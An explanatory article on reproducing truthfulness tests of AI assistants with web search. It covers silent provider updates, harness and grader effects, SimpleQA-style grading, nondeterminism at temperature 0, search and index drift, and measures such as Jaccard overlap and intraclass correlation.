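# Reproducing truthfulness tests of AI assistants that search the web and change without notice

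## What repeating a truthfulness test requires

A truthfulness test of an AI assistant consists of factual questions and an answer key. A tester puts the questions to the assistant, compares each reply with the key and reports the share of correct answers as the truthfulness score. Some tests use a bare model, which is only the trained weights, a large file of numbers that produces answers from what it learned in training. Assistants such as ChatGPT add hidden instructions, safety filters and web search to a model, and their providers change these parts without changing the assistant's name. Anyone who repeats a test on such an assistant a few months later may be testing a different system, and often has no way to tell.

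Take a case with invented numbers. In March a tester puts 500 questions to an assistant with web search and counts 400 correct answers, a score of 80%. In June the same questions, put to an assistant of the same name, yield 380 correct answers, or 76%. Several explanations fit:

- Chance. The assistant can answer the same question differently on two runs even if nothing has changed.
- The web. A page that held some of the answers went offline, or the search engine now ranks a worse page above it.
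- An outdated key. A minister left office in May. The assistant names the successor, the key still holds the predecessor, and the tester marks a true answer wrong.
- A silent update. The provider altered the assistant, for instance by instructing it to decline more often, and did not tie the change to a public version and date.
- A different grader. The tester used another AI model to mark the replies, and that model changed in the meantime.

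Only the changes to the web and to the assistant would give users worse answers than in March. An outdated answer key or a new grader lowers the score even when the replies are as true as before. The causes can also cancel out. If an update raised the score by three points and lost pages lowered it by three, the score would stay at 80% and the tester would see no change.

### The parts behind a score

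The score S depends on nine inputs:

S = f(W, P, T, I, t, Q, K, G, ε)

W stands for the weights, P for the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model, which the user usually does not see), T for the tools and other software around the model, I for the search index (the stored copy of web pages that a search engine looks through and ranks) and t for time. Q is the set of questions, K the answer key, G the grader and ε chance. The function has two stages. For a question q the assistant produces a reply

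a = A(q; W, P, T, I, t, ε)

and the grader then compares a with the key's entry k. S is the share of questions for which G(q, k, a) comes out as "correct". Chance can enter a second time here, if the grader is itself a language model. Time needs a letter of its own although the index already varies with it, because an assistant may receive the day's date in its instructions and because a question about the "current" holder of an office changes its right answer.

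In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) treat anything that may materially affect the behaviour under test as part of a hosted system. Besides weights and prompts, they list retrieval components, misuse classifiers (programs that screen requests), safety filters, text-generation settings, hardware, and the routing that decides where a request goes. These parts form the deployed system, and their exact state at one moment is its configuration. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes to such systems into layers. The model layer covers new or compressed weights. The system layer covers prompts, classifiers, retrieval and routing. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other programs call the model. This layer is easy to overlook, but it matters here because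 testers often work through the API while the public uses the chatbot.

A different kind of test gives a sense of how much the software around a model can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives two headline scores for the same named model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day. The scores come from two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each turn of the game to the model and determines what the model can carry forward. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

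The two headline runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly the whole gap. Effort also had a large effect in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and, oddly, 35.2% with no reasoning at all. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

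ARC-AGI-3 does not test truthfulness and involves no web search or factual questions, so the size of the gap does not indicate how far a truthfulness score would move. But the gap does show that a name and a date do not identify what someone tested. Readers quickly lost sight of this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison, which the outlet had itself published, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the 7.8% came from the other harness.

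### What a test of downloaded weights can fix

Some developers publish their models' weights. A tester who downloads them can compute a hash of the file and publish it with the score. The hash is a short string that in practice changes if any part of the file changes, so anyone can later use it to check that they have the same file. A public model name doesn't give this assurance, because the provider decides which system handles requests sent to that name.

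| Input | Bare model on the tester's own machine | Deployed assistant with search |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | File hash fixes them | Provider holds them; the tester sees a name |
| System prompt | Tester writes and saves it | Provider writes it, usually out of sight |
| Tools and filters | Tester leaves them out | Provider controls most of them |
| Search index | None | Changes outside the tester's control |
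| Time | Matters mainly for the key | Acts on nearly every other input |
| Questions | Tester saves them | Tester saves them |
| Answer key | Tester saves it, but facts can change | Same |
| Grader | A written rule or downloaded weights can fix it | Same |
| Chance | Tester can reduce it | Tester can reduce it less |

The left-hand column still has gaps. A hash can confirm that the weights are unchanged, but not the hardware and software that run them, and small numerical differences there can change an answer even when the tester has switched off deliberate randomness. A tester who rents the same open model from a hosting company may not know exactly what is running. Abraham and Bucknall found that one host served the open model gpt-oss-120b in a stated compressed number format, MXFP4, while another served the same weights at a precision it did not disclose. The answer key may also contain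 factual errors, which preserving it does not correct.

The larger objection is that a bare-model test doesn't measure how truthful an assistant is when it searches the web. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,000 questions designed for models without search, to measure what a model has stored. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) put 783 questions about settled, older facts to commercial models with search off and then on. GPT-5's score rose from 75.5% to 90.7% and that of the smaller GPT-5-mini from 52.3% to 84.6%. The gap between them shrank from 23 points to 6, so someone choosing between them on the no-search scores would have greatly overestimated the difference. (These models ran on OpenAI's servers, so even the no-search runs were not strictly bare-model tests.) The higher scores with search are also less repeatable. Kale releases the questions and the procedure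 for others to reuse, but concedes that retrieval from the live web cannot be repeated exactly.

### Correct, wrong and declined answers

A single percentage of correct answers does not show whether the assistant got the other questions wrong or declined them. The usual grading scheme comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI released in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A reply is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is wrong if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it hedges. If it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it, the grade is "not attempted", here called declined. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup; the answer is Wout Weghorst. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk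 scored, but I am not totally sure" counts as wrong. "I don't know" counts as declined, and so does advising the user to search the internet.

Suppose that in the invented case the March run had 75 wrong and 25 declined answers, and the June run had 60 of each. The share of correct answers fell from 80% to 76%, but the share correct among attempted questions rose from 84% to 86%. Wei and colleagues also describe a score that gives one point for a correct answer, none for a declined one and minus p for a wrong one. The June run scores higher than the March run if p is greater than 4/3, that is, if a wrong answer does somewhat more harm than a right one does good. Whether the assistant got worse therefore depends on p, which the tester has to choose, and a report that gives only the 80% and the 76% hides that choice.

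The grades can also be disputed. Wei and colleagues used a ChatGPT model as grader, read 300 of its decisions and disagreed with two. Haas and colleagues looked for hard cases by applying the same grading instructions ten times to each reply, with increased randomness, and reading the replies whose grades varied most. These included approximate numbers, soft refusals, and statements that the model could not find the person in question. An assistant with search has more reason to make such a statement than a model without it, because it may have searched and found nothing. A small change of grader could therefore shift a group of answers from declined to wrong.

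The grader, at least, can be kept the same. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) grades replies with one model using the SimpleQA template, then checks the grades with two methods that others can preserve. One is a second grader model with open weights. The other is a text-matching rule that looks for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence and, if it finds none, looks for the reference answer. The rule is crude, but it will always give the same reply the same grade.

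Search also changes which of the three outcomes a tester should want. A model without search should say so when it doesn't know a fact. An assistant that could have looked the fact up but tells the user to do it has failed at its task, yet both get the grade "declined". When a question has no answer, the assistant should decline, and search can make it less likely to do so. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search over a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Half of its 1,188 questions were unanswerable, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?", "How many eggs do tigers lay?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?" (the country or the US state?). Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered the rate of appropriate declining on the other half from 54.7% to 47.7%.

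One small model, Hermes3-3B, lowers that second average considerably because its rate fell by more than half. The rates of the other eight models fell by about two and a half points on average, and one of them did not fall at all. A decline still seems plausible, because an assistant that has retrieved several pages about the World Cup has material for an answer even when no answer exists. The correct grade can change over time here too, since declining to name the 2030 winner is correct in 2026 but will not be in 2031.

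### Three aims of repetition

Computer science has standard terms for repeating a study, but they fit badly here. ACM, the main professional society for computing, currently calls a result reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the original authors' materials, and replicable if the group can obtain it with its own (*Artifact Review and Badging*). (*New Changes to Badging Terminology* records that ACM once swapped the two terms, so older papers may use them the other way round.) ACM's fuller definition of reproducibility requires the same measuring system under the same operating conditions. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) found that studies of commercial models meet neither definition, because the model can change between the two attempts, and drops the distinction.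 It is clearer to ask what the person repeating the test wants to know.

**Repeating the measurement on the same system** requires the March configuration and, for an assistant with search, the web as its search engine presented it in March. If both are available and the score differs by more than chance allows, either the original claim was wrong or the two testers worked differently. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that this inference fails when the system may have changed, because the tester can't rule out that change as the reason for the different score. Incomplete or broken study materials can also prevent a repeat. Angermeir and colleagues took 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI models and had published their materials. Thirteen of the packages were incomplete or would not run. Of the remaining five studies, the team fully reproduced none, and two appeared to reproduce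 in part.

**Recomputing the result from saved outputs.** This requires the old replies, the key and the grading procedure, but not the assistant. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) studied how consistently models extract the structure of a prompt, which is again not a truthfulness test. By 17 August 2026, about ten weeks after the measurements, the hosting company had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models the study names, but Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs and could rerun most of the analysis from them. The rerun mattered because two equally reasonable rules for merging repeated measurements gave headline figures 7.1 percentage points apart. In the March and June case, a tester with both sets of replies could mark them all with one grader and a key corrected for each date. That would remove two of the five explanations with little work, leaving chance, the web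 and the silent update. It could not show what a fresh run would produce.

Researchers have to save the assistant's replies when they run the test, because a careful description of the test can't replace them. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) warns that a study can report the exact model name, version, access date and prompts and still become unrepeatable once the provider retires the model.

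To check whether the finding holds for today's system, the tester runs the same questions on the current system of that name and grades the answers with an up-to-date answer key. The tester does not need the old configuration for this, and a different score does not show that the original score was wrong.

A regulator who has approved an assistant mainly needs to know whether the system on offer is still the one that passed. If it is, the approval stands; otherwise, the regulator needs a new test of the current system. Only saved outputs can show what an assistant told people last spring. A researcher who doubts a published figure should begin by recomputing it. If the claim is about causes, for example that search makes a model decline to answer less often, the researcher also needs the same system again, because otherwise an update could have produced the effect. A user needs to know how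 truthful the assistant is now, rather than in March, in the interface where they type their questions. A test through the API may not show that, because none of the seven providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that run both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated version of the model is serving the chatbot.

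## Variation between runs on the same day

An assistant with search can give opposite answers to the same question within minutes. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) asked Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the ordinary search results, whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. It answered no and listed Soria's neighbours, but five minutes later it answered yes. A truthfulness test that included this question would have marked one run correct and the other wrong.

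Run-to-run variation is a difference of this kind between answers to the same question, with no known change to the system. It is the ε in the formula for the score. A tester needs to know how much the score varies from run to run before attributing a lower score in June to lost pages or a silent update.

### Before the assistant searches

When a user types the Soria question into an assistant, the model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that serves the model picks one. If a setting called temperature is above zero, the software draws at random, and more probable tokens come up more often. A number called a seed fixes the sequence of random draws. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the seed has no effect, and in theory the same question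 should produce the same text every time.

A model's answers often differ between runs, partly because the probabilities it assigns to tokens shift slightly. The model computes many long sums for every token. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

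The order of addition changes mainly because of batching, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. A server handles requests from many users together in batches, and the batch size can affect how the software divides each sum among the processor's cores. The same question can therefore get a different answer because more people are using the service at that moment. The server may be repeatable, so that an identical set of requests would always produce identical outputs, but a tester sends only one of those requests and can't see the others.

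Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so responses can differ in wording without differing in truthfulness. The engineers then replaced the routines that compute the model's sums with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate trial with a smaller model.

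According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the cache is a second reason, besides batching, why SGLang, a widely used serving program, does not repeat its outputs at temperature 0. Hardware also matters. For *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four open models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% on another. A tiny numerical change can reverse such a near-tie, and every later token then depends on different preceding text.

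Yuan and colleagues measured the largest effect on a small reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a short set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups when the computer used a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's standard deviation with 16-bit numbers was 1 point. The 9-point result is therefore close to a worst case, because the test is short and the model's long reasoning lets an early difference grow over thousands of tokens. Neither set contains the short factual questions used in a truthfulness test.

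The two groups disagree about one part of the explanation. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the timing of parallel threads inside the processor. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this as the usual cause, pointing out that one processor, given the same multiplication 1,000 times, returned the same result each time. The dispute matters little to someone testing a hosted assistant, because the provider controls the hardware, the number format and the batches. Providers have no complete fix in wide use. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the earlier batch-independent routines still give different results on different types of processor, and proposes routines that give the same result on all of them.

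A fixed seed does not help much either. Above temperature 0, it repeats the random draws, but the probabilities they are applied to differ slightly between runs. Neither setting affects what a search engine returns.

### From the first search to the final answer

The assistant may or may not search before it answers the Soria question. Some products always search, while others leave the choice to the model. Kirsten and colleagues tested one of the latter, a version of GPT-4o with an optional search tool. It answered 249 questions about capital cities correctly without searching. When they asked about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death soon after he died, it lacked current information and wrongly answered that he was alive. When the choice is close, the model may search in one run and rely on stored information in the next.

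When an assistant searches, its model writes the query, so near-ties between tokens can change the query too. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) hypothesizes that the sequence of tools a model calls repeats far more reliably than the content of each call, such as the words of a query. Some support comes from *Ask Again*, in which Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put the same prompts to public assistants 50 times each. Perplexity used the same query throughout in 298 of 400 sets of repeats, while ChatGPT did so in only two.

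*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models on 100 tasks, ten times each, and found that the first search query largely determined the rest of the path. A Llama model's runs diverged by the second step on about half of the tasks, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right less often on the tasks where its runs diverged early (72% vs. 86%), but harder tasks could explain both the early divergence and the errors.

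The search engine may return different results for the same query. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) tested Reddit's generative search, which answers from Reddit posts, by sending queries and immediately repeating them. A repeat tended to bring back either the same posts or a substantially different set. In smaller communities, the answer was nearly word for word the same in 74.8% of cases when the posts were the same, and in 0.01% when they differed. Almost all of the variation on that system came from differences in which posts were retrieved.

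A search service or web page can also respond too slowly. The assistant may then answer from the information it already has or fail altogether, and testers treat failures differently. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave each run 120 seconds and counted a timeout as a wrong answer. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues allowed 180 seconds and up to two retries, then excluded failed requests. Slow responses at one time of day would lower the score under the first rule but only shrink the sample under the second.

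Finally, the model picks which of the results to read. One run on Soria might open an encyclopedia entry that lists the neighbouring provinces, while another might open a travel page that describes "northern Spain" loosely. Even so, *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which tests agents through a commercial search service, notes that two runs on the same question can follow different paths, use different numbers of searches and still both succeed. Its questions have answers that do not change and that appear in many well-indexed sources. Runs that follow different paths are less likely to both succeed when only one page contains the fact.

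### How small differences add up

Let pᵢ be the probability that step i comes out the same in a second run, given that all earlier steps did. The probability that the whole path repeats is then

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an assistant has a 0.95 probability of taking its usual action at each of ten steps, it follows its usual path with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. About four runs in ten therefore take a different path, even though each step looks reliable. With twenty steps, the probability of following the usual path falls to 36%.

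The probability of getting the same answer is higher than that of following the same path, since different paths often lead to the same answer. If 60% of runs follow the original path and always reach the original answer, and nine out of ten of the other runs reach it too, the answers agree in 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.9 = 96% of cases. How much the variation matters for a truthfulness score depends on how often a different path leads to a different answer, which has to be measured.

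A small early difference between two runs can change the final result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a programming task in Django, a web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

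### Yes, no or mixed within five minutes

The Soria question comes from an experiment by Kirsten and colleagues that tested whether such differences change the overall verdict. They took questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and kept those whose answer can only be yes, no or mixed. They put each question to five engines, then repeated it after five minutes and after 24 hours. They ran this series twice, once at temperature 0 and once at each engine's default temperature. A language model labelled the answers. The table gives the share of questions whose label changed from the first run.

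| Engine | 5 minutes, temperature 0 | 24 hours, temperature 0 | 5 minutes, default | 24 hours, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with optional search | 9% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| GPT-4o Search | 16% | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Google AI Overview | 17% | 16% | 11% | 17% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 27% | 28% | 27% | 24% |

In the temperature-0 series, the verdict changed on between 9% and 27% of the questions within five minutes. GPT-4o Search and AI Overview have no temperature control, so both series used the same setting for these two engines. AI Overview still scored 17% in one series and 11% in the other, so differences of a few points elsewhere in the table should not be given much weight. The larger drop for GPT-4o with optional search, from 18% to 9%, suggests that a lower temperature can make verdicts more consistent. Sonar, whose default temperature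 is already low at 0.2, showed no improvement.

At temperature 0, the rates after a day are almost the same as after five minutes. Most of the disagreement a tester would find the next morning would therefore have appeared within minutes, so overnight changes on the web don't explain it. Over weeks and months, the sources do turn over substantially.

These percentages include changes from yes to mixed as well as from yes to no, so they are not error rates. A change from yes to no on a question with a definite answer means that one of the answers was false, but a change from yes to mixed may only mean that a qualification was added. Some of the changes may also come from the labelling model, which could label two similar hedged answers differently.

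### The first item in 60,000 answers

Two runs give only a rough idea of how an assistant behaves on a question. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues sent 200 prompts, each asking for a list, to the public web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity without logging in. They sent each prompt to each engine 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. This produced 60,000 responses in 1,200 cells, where a cell is one combination of prompt, engine and country. They collected all the responses between 11 and 14 July 2026, and a typical cell took three to seven minutes.

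Two answers from the same cell named different first items 32% of the time. The first item never changed in 315 cells, but only 65 cells had the same list every time. Even when two answers contained exactly the same items, their first items differed 8% of the time.

Gradual change is an unlikely explanation because the collection time was short, and answers from the beginning and end of a cell were as similar as answers seconds apart. Visible sources and search queries also explained little of the variation, and lists often differed even when both were the same. The researchers scored the similarity of two lists from 0 to 1, with more weight on the top places. Pairs of ChatGPT answers that used the same query and cited the same websites averaged 0.82, while pairs with the same query but different websites averaged 0.77.

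This seems to conflict with the Reddit result, where the same posts usually led to nearly the same text. One possible reason is that more of the retrieval was visible in one study than in the other. Two ChatGPT answers may cite the same website but draw on different pages of it, or on pages that neither cites. The public assistants may also sample at a higher temperature, which their web versions do not reveal. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues say that the visible traces are incomplete and that they can't separate retrieval from generation, routing or experiments by the provider. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) reports the same difficulty. New names kept appearing over ten repeats on a commercial research assistant, and nobody outside the company could tell whether new pages or new summaries of the same pages were responsible.

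Results vary less between runs when researchers hold the documents fixed. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests how well models sort research papers into a scheme of topics. Over three runs with a fixed set of papers, the standard deviation on one of its measures was at most 0.43 points for each of the twelve models. It was higher when the systems searched for papers on their own.

*Ask Again* measured whether answers agreed with each other, not whether they were true. One prompt asks for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in all of their answers, while Perplexity named the same three sports every time, none of them Kambala. Each engine was stable, but that doesn't show which list is better, and both may be acceptable. The 32% would also be a poor estimate for a typical truthfulness test, because the study deliberately excluded questions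 with a single answer, such as who carried the US flag at the 2014 Olympics, and found that answers to objective prompts were clearly more stable than answers to subjective ones.

### How far the score moves

A score can vary much less between runs than the individual answers do, because changes from correct to wrong partly cancel changes from wrong to correct. Suppose 80 of 500 answers change between two runs, independently and with equal chances in each direction. The score will typically change by about √80, or nine questions, which is 1.8 percentage points. In the invented March and June example, the score fell by 20 questions, a little more than twice that.

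Repeated runs of real agents vary by about this much. *QRAE* (2026) reports five complete runs of a search agent on FRAMES, a test whose questions require facts from several documents. The average success rate was 40.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests assistants that use tools and images, reports standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points for two agents rerun three times. Repeatedly grading the same saved runs with a language model gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.8 points, about as much variation as rerunning the agents.

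The largest study of the problem concerns programming, with no web search. Bjarnason and colleagues ran every combination of three open models, two harnesses and two temperatures ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, in which an agent has to repair reported software faults. This produced 60,000 task runs. Automated tests decided whether a repair worked, so a language model's grading can't explain the variation. The best and worst of ten identical evaluations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the model, harness and temperature. A developer who ran the test once before and once after a change could easily mistake a chance gain of two or three points for progress.

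Temperature 0 did not narrow the spread between runs in any of the six pairs of model and harness, and in some pairs the spread was wider. It could also change the average score. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both. Testers who choose temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore measure performance that differs from what users get.

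The average also does not show which tasks an agent can solve reliably. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. An assistant with a truthfulness score of 80% could likewise answer the same four fifths of the questions correctly every time, or have an 80% chance of answering each one correctly. In the second case, a user who asks the same question twice might get a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next.

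The intraclass correlation (ICC) distinguishes these cases. Give each answer a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it is not. Then

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

where σ_b² is the variance between questions, that is, how much the questions differ in their average result over many runs, and σ_w² is the variance within questions, from one run to the next. The ICC is thus the variance between questions divided by the total variance. For the assistant that always gets the same four fifths right it is 1, and for the one with an 80% chance on every question it is 0. On a test of 100 questions, the first assistant would score 80% every time, and the second would have a standard deviation of four points.

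Mustahsan and colleagues, of the search company You.com, measured the ICC in October 2025 with 64 trials per question. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which require reasoning and tools and have three levels of difficulty, and 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES. Another model, o4-mini, graded the answers. They follow a convention that rates an ICC of at least 0.75 as good and one below 0.5 as poor. On the two easier levels of GAIA, GPT-4o with search had ICCs of 0.56 and 0.66, and GPT-5 with search had 0.77 and 0.75. The table gives the results for the hardest level and three of the FRAMES results. Its last column is calculated from the published variance between questions and the ICC.

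| Test and model | Accuracy | ICC | Variance between questions | Variance within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 3, GPT-4o with search | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GAIA level 3, GPT-5 with search | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o without search | 38.2% | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o with search | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 with search | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

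On GAIA level 3, GPT-4o's answers varied less from run to run than GPT-5's (last column), because GPT-4o nearly always failed. Its ICC is still lower, 0.30 compared with 0.63, because almost every question was too hard for it, which leaves little variance between questions. Mustahsan and colleagues read the higher ICC as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more accurate, but the variation between runs suggests it is not more consistent. An assistant that gets nearly everything right can also have a low ICC although its score hardly moves. The variance within questions is therefore more useful than the ICC for repeating a truthfulness test. For GPT-5 on FRAMES, it implies a standard deviation of about four points for a single run of 50 questions, and about one point for a run of 1,000 similar questions.

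The two GPT-4o rows for FRAMES do not suggest that search makes a score harder to repeat. With search, accuracy was 25 points higher and the variance within questions was, if anything, slightly lower. However, the sample is only 50 questions, and the version with search is a separate model, not the same model with search turned on. Still, when search reliably finds the right document, the model can give the same correct answer every time instead of an uncertain guess.

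## Changes in web pages, indexes and rankings

Search makes an assistant's answers more repeatable only while it keeps finding the right document. Between March and June, someone may edit or delete that document, or the search engine may index new pages and rank them above it. Index drift is change over time in which pages an index holds, what those pages say and how the engine ranks them. It can change an assistant's answer from correct to wrong, or from wrong to correct, without any change to the model's weights.

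### From a page to an answer

Suppose a test asks what year a bridge opened. In March the assistant finds a local history society's website, reads that the bridge opened in 1894, and answers correctly. In June the same model answers the same question with 1896.

The page itself may have changed. The society may have rebuilt its website and dropped the page, or a volunteer may have mistyped the year.

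A change to a web page usually reaches the assistant late, because search engines use an index of stored copies rather than the live web. A program called a crawler collects these copies and revisits each page at intervals. Between visits, the index can keep supplying a page that its owner has already corrected or deleted. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how long ten public assistants took to cite new pages. The pages described an invented concept that had never appeared on the web, so any citation for it had to come from these pages. Eight assistants cited them within seven days, with delays ranging from 24 hours to more than five days. In a separate trial on another topic, one assistant cited a new page within an hour. These delays include the time taken by ranking and selection as well as crawling. Two assistants tested on the same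 afternoon may therefore be searching versions of the web that are days apart.

The page may also stay in the index but rank lower. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet in the United States to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model with web search, through an API that lists the pages each search returned. The model consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. All 22,315 page addresses it cited were on the lists. It cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first, 12.2% of those in places six to ten and 3.5% of those in places eleven to twenty. If newer pages pushed the history society's page from first place to fifteenth, the assistant would probably stop citing it.

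A tester can't easily observe this ranking from outside. For the queries the model wrote, 97% of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results and 99% from Bing's top 30. A tester who saved the Google results in March as a record of what the assistant could find would have saved mostly different pages.

Finally, the model chooses which pages to rely on. In June its search may return the society's page beside a new travel site that gives 1896, and the model may use the travel site's date. The order of the pages can affect this choice even when their content is the same. Chen and Koudas gave two models the same eight sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the order. OpenAI's model cited whichever source came first in 60% of answers and whichever came last in 43%. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, position made no difference.

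### Comparing two lists of sources

Most studies of index drift compare the sources that an assistant cites on two occasions. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap. For two sets of sources A and B,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The numerator is the number of sources that appear in both sets, and the denominator is the number that appear in at least one. Suppose the March answer cites pages a, b, c, d and e, and the June answer cites c, d, e, f and g. Three pages appear in both answers and seven appear in at least one, so the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. The overlap ranges from 0, when the sets have no sources in common, to 1, when they are identical.

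The overlap is lower than the share of pages that remained. In the example, three of the five March pages (60%) remained, but the overlap is 0.43. When both lists have the same length, the share that remained is 2J/(1 + J), where J is the overlap. An overlap of 0.35 therefore means that about half, rather than a third, of the sources on the first list are also on the second.

Measured overlap also depends on what counts as the same source. Two answers that cite different pages of one newspaper overlap if the researcher counts websites (domains) but not if the researcher counts individual pages (URLs). *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared the citations of four assistants on 15 commercial prompts and found very low mean overlap, though it was more than three times as high by website (0.027) as by page (0.008).

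### From one day to the next

Kirsten and colleagues ran their searches in July or August 2025 and again in September, about two months later. The links in ordinary Google results overlapped by 45%, and those in Google's AI Overviews by only 18%. If the lists stayed the same length, about six in ten ordinary links and three in ten AI Overview links survived. The topics covered by the results remained largely stable, so many of the new pages must have covered similar topics to the old ones.

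Ordinary search results are a better guide to index drift than AI Overviews, because no language model rewrites the query or picks the sources for each answer. The 18% figure reflects both drift and run-to-run variation. Two AI Overviews produced minutes apart can reach opposite verdicts, and they may well cite different pages too. To estimate how much of the two-month turnover is drift, we would need to know how much the sources overlap between two AI Overviews produced at nearly the same time.

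*Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) allows this comparison over a shorter period. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity 32 German-language questions about telecoms, laptops, running shoes and house sales every day from 24 January to 20 March 2026, with some gaps. The mean overlap between the sources cited on consecutive days ranged from 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the topic. Schulte and colleagues read an overlap of 0.35 as a daily turnover of 65%, but that is 65% of the two days' combined list. If the two lists were equally long, about half of one day's sources would return the next day at that overlap.

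The team then asked the same questions up to ten times within 24 hours. The overlap between these repeats ranged from 0.32 to 0.43, almost the same as the overlap between days. For laptops, the overlap was 0.34 between days and 0.33 between repeats; for telecoms, it was 0.42 and 0.43. The overlap between days was slightly higher than between repeats in two of the four topics and slightly lower in the other two. Most of the apparent daily turnover is therefore run-to-run variation, as Schulte and colleagues also conclude.

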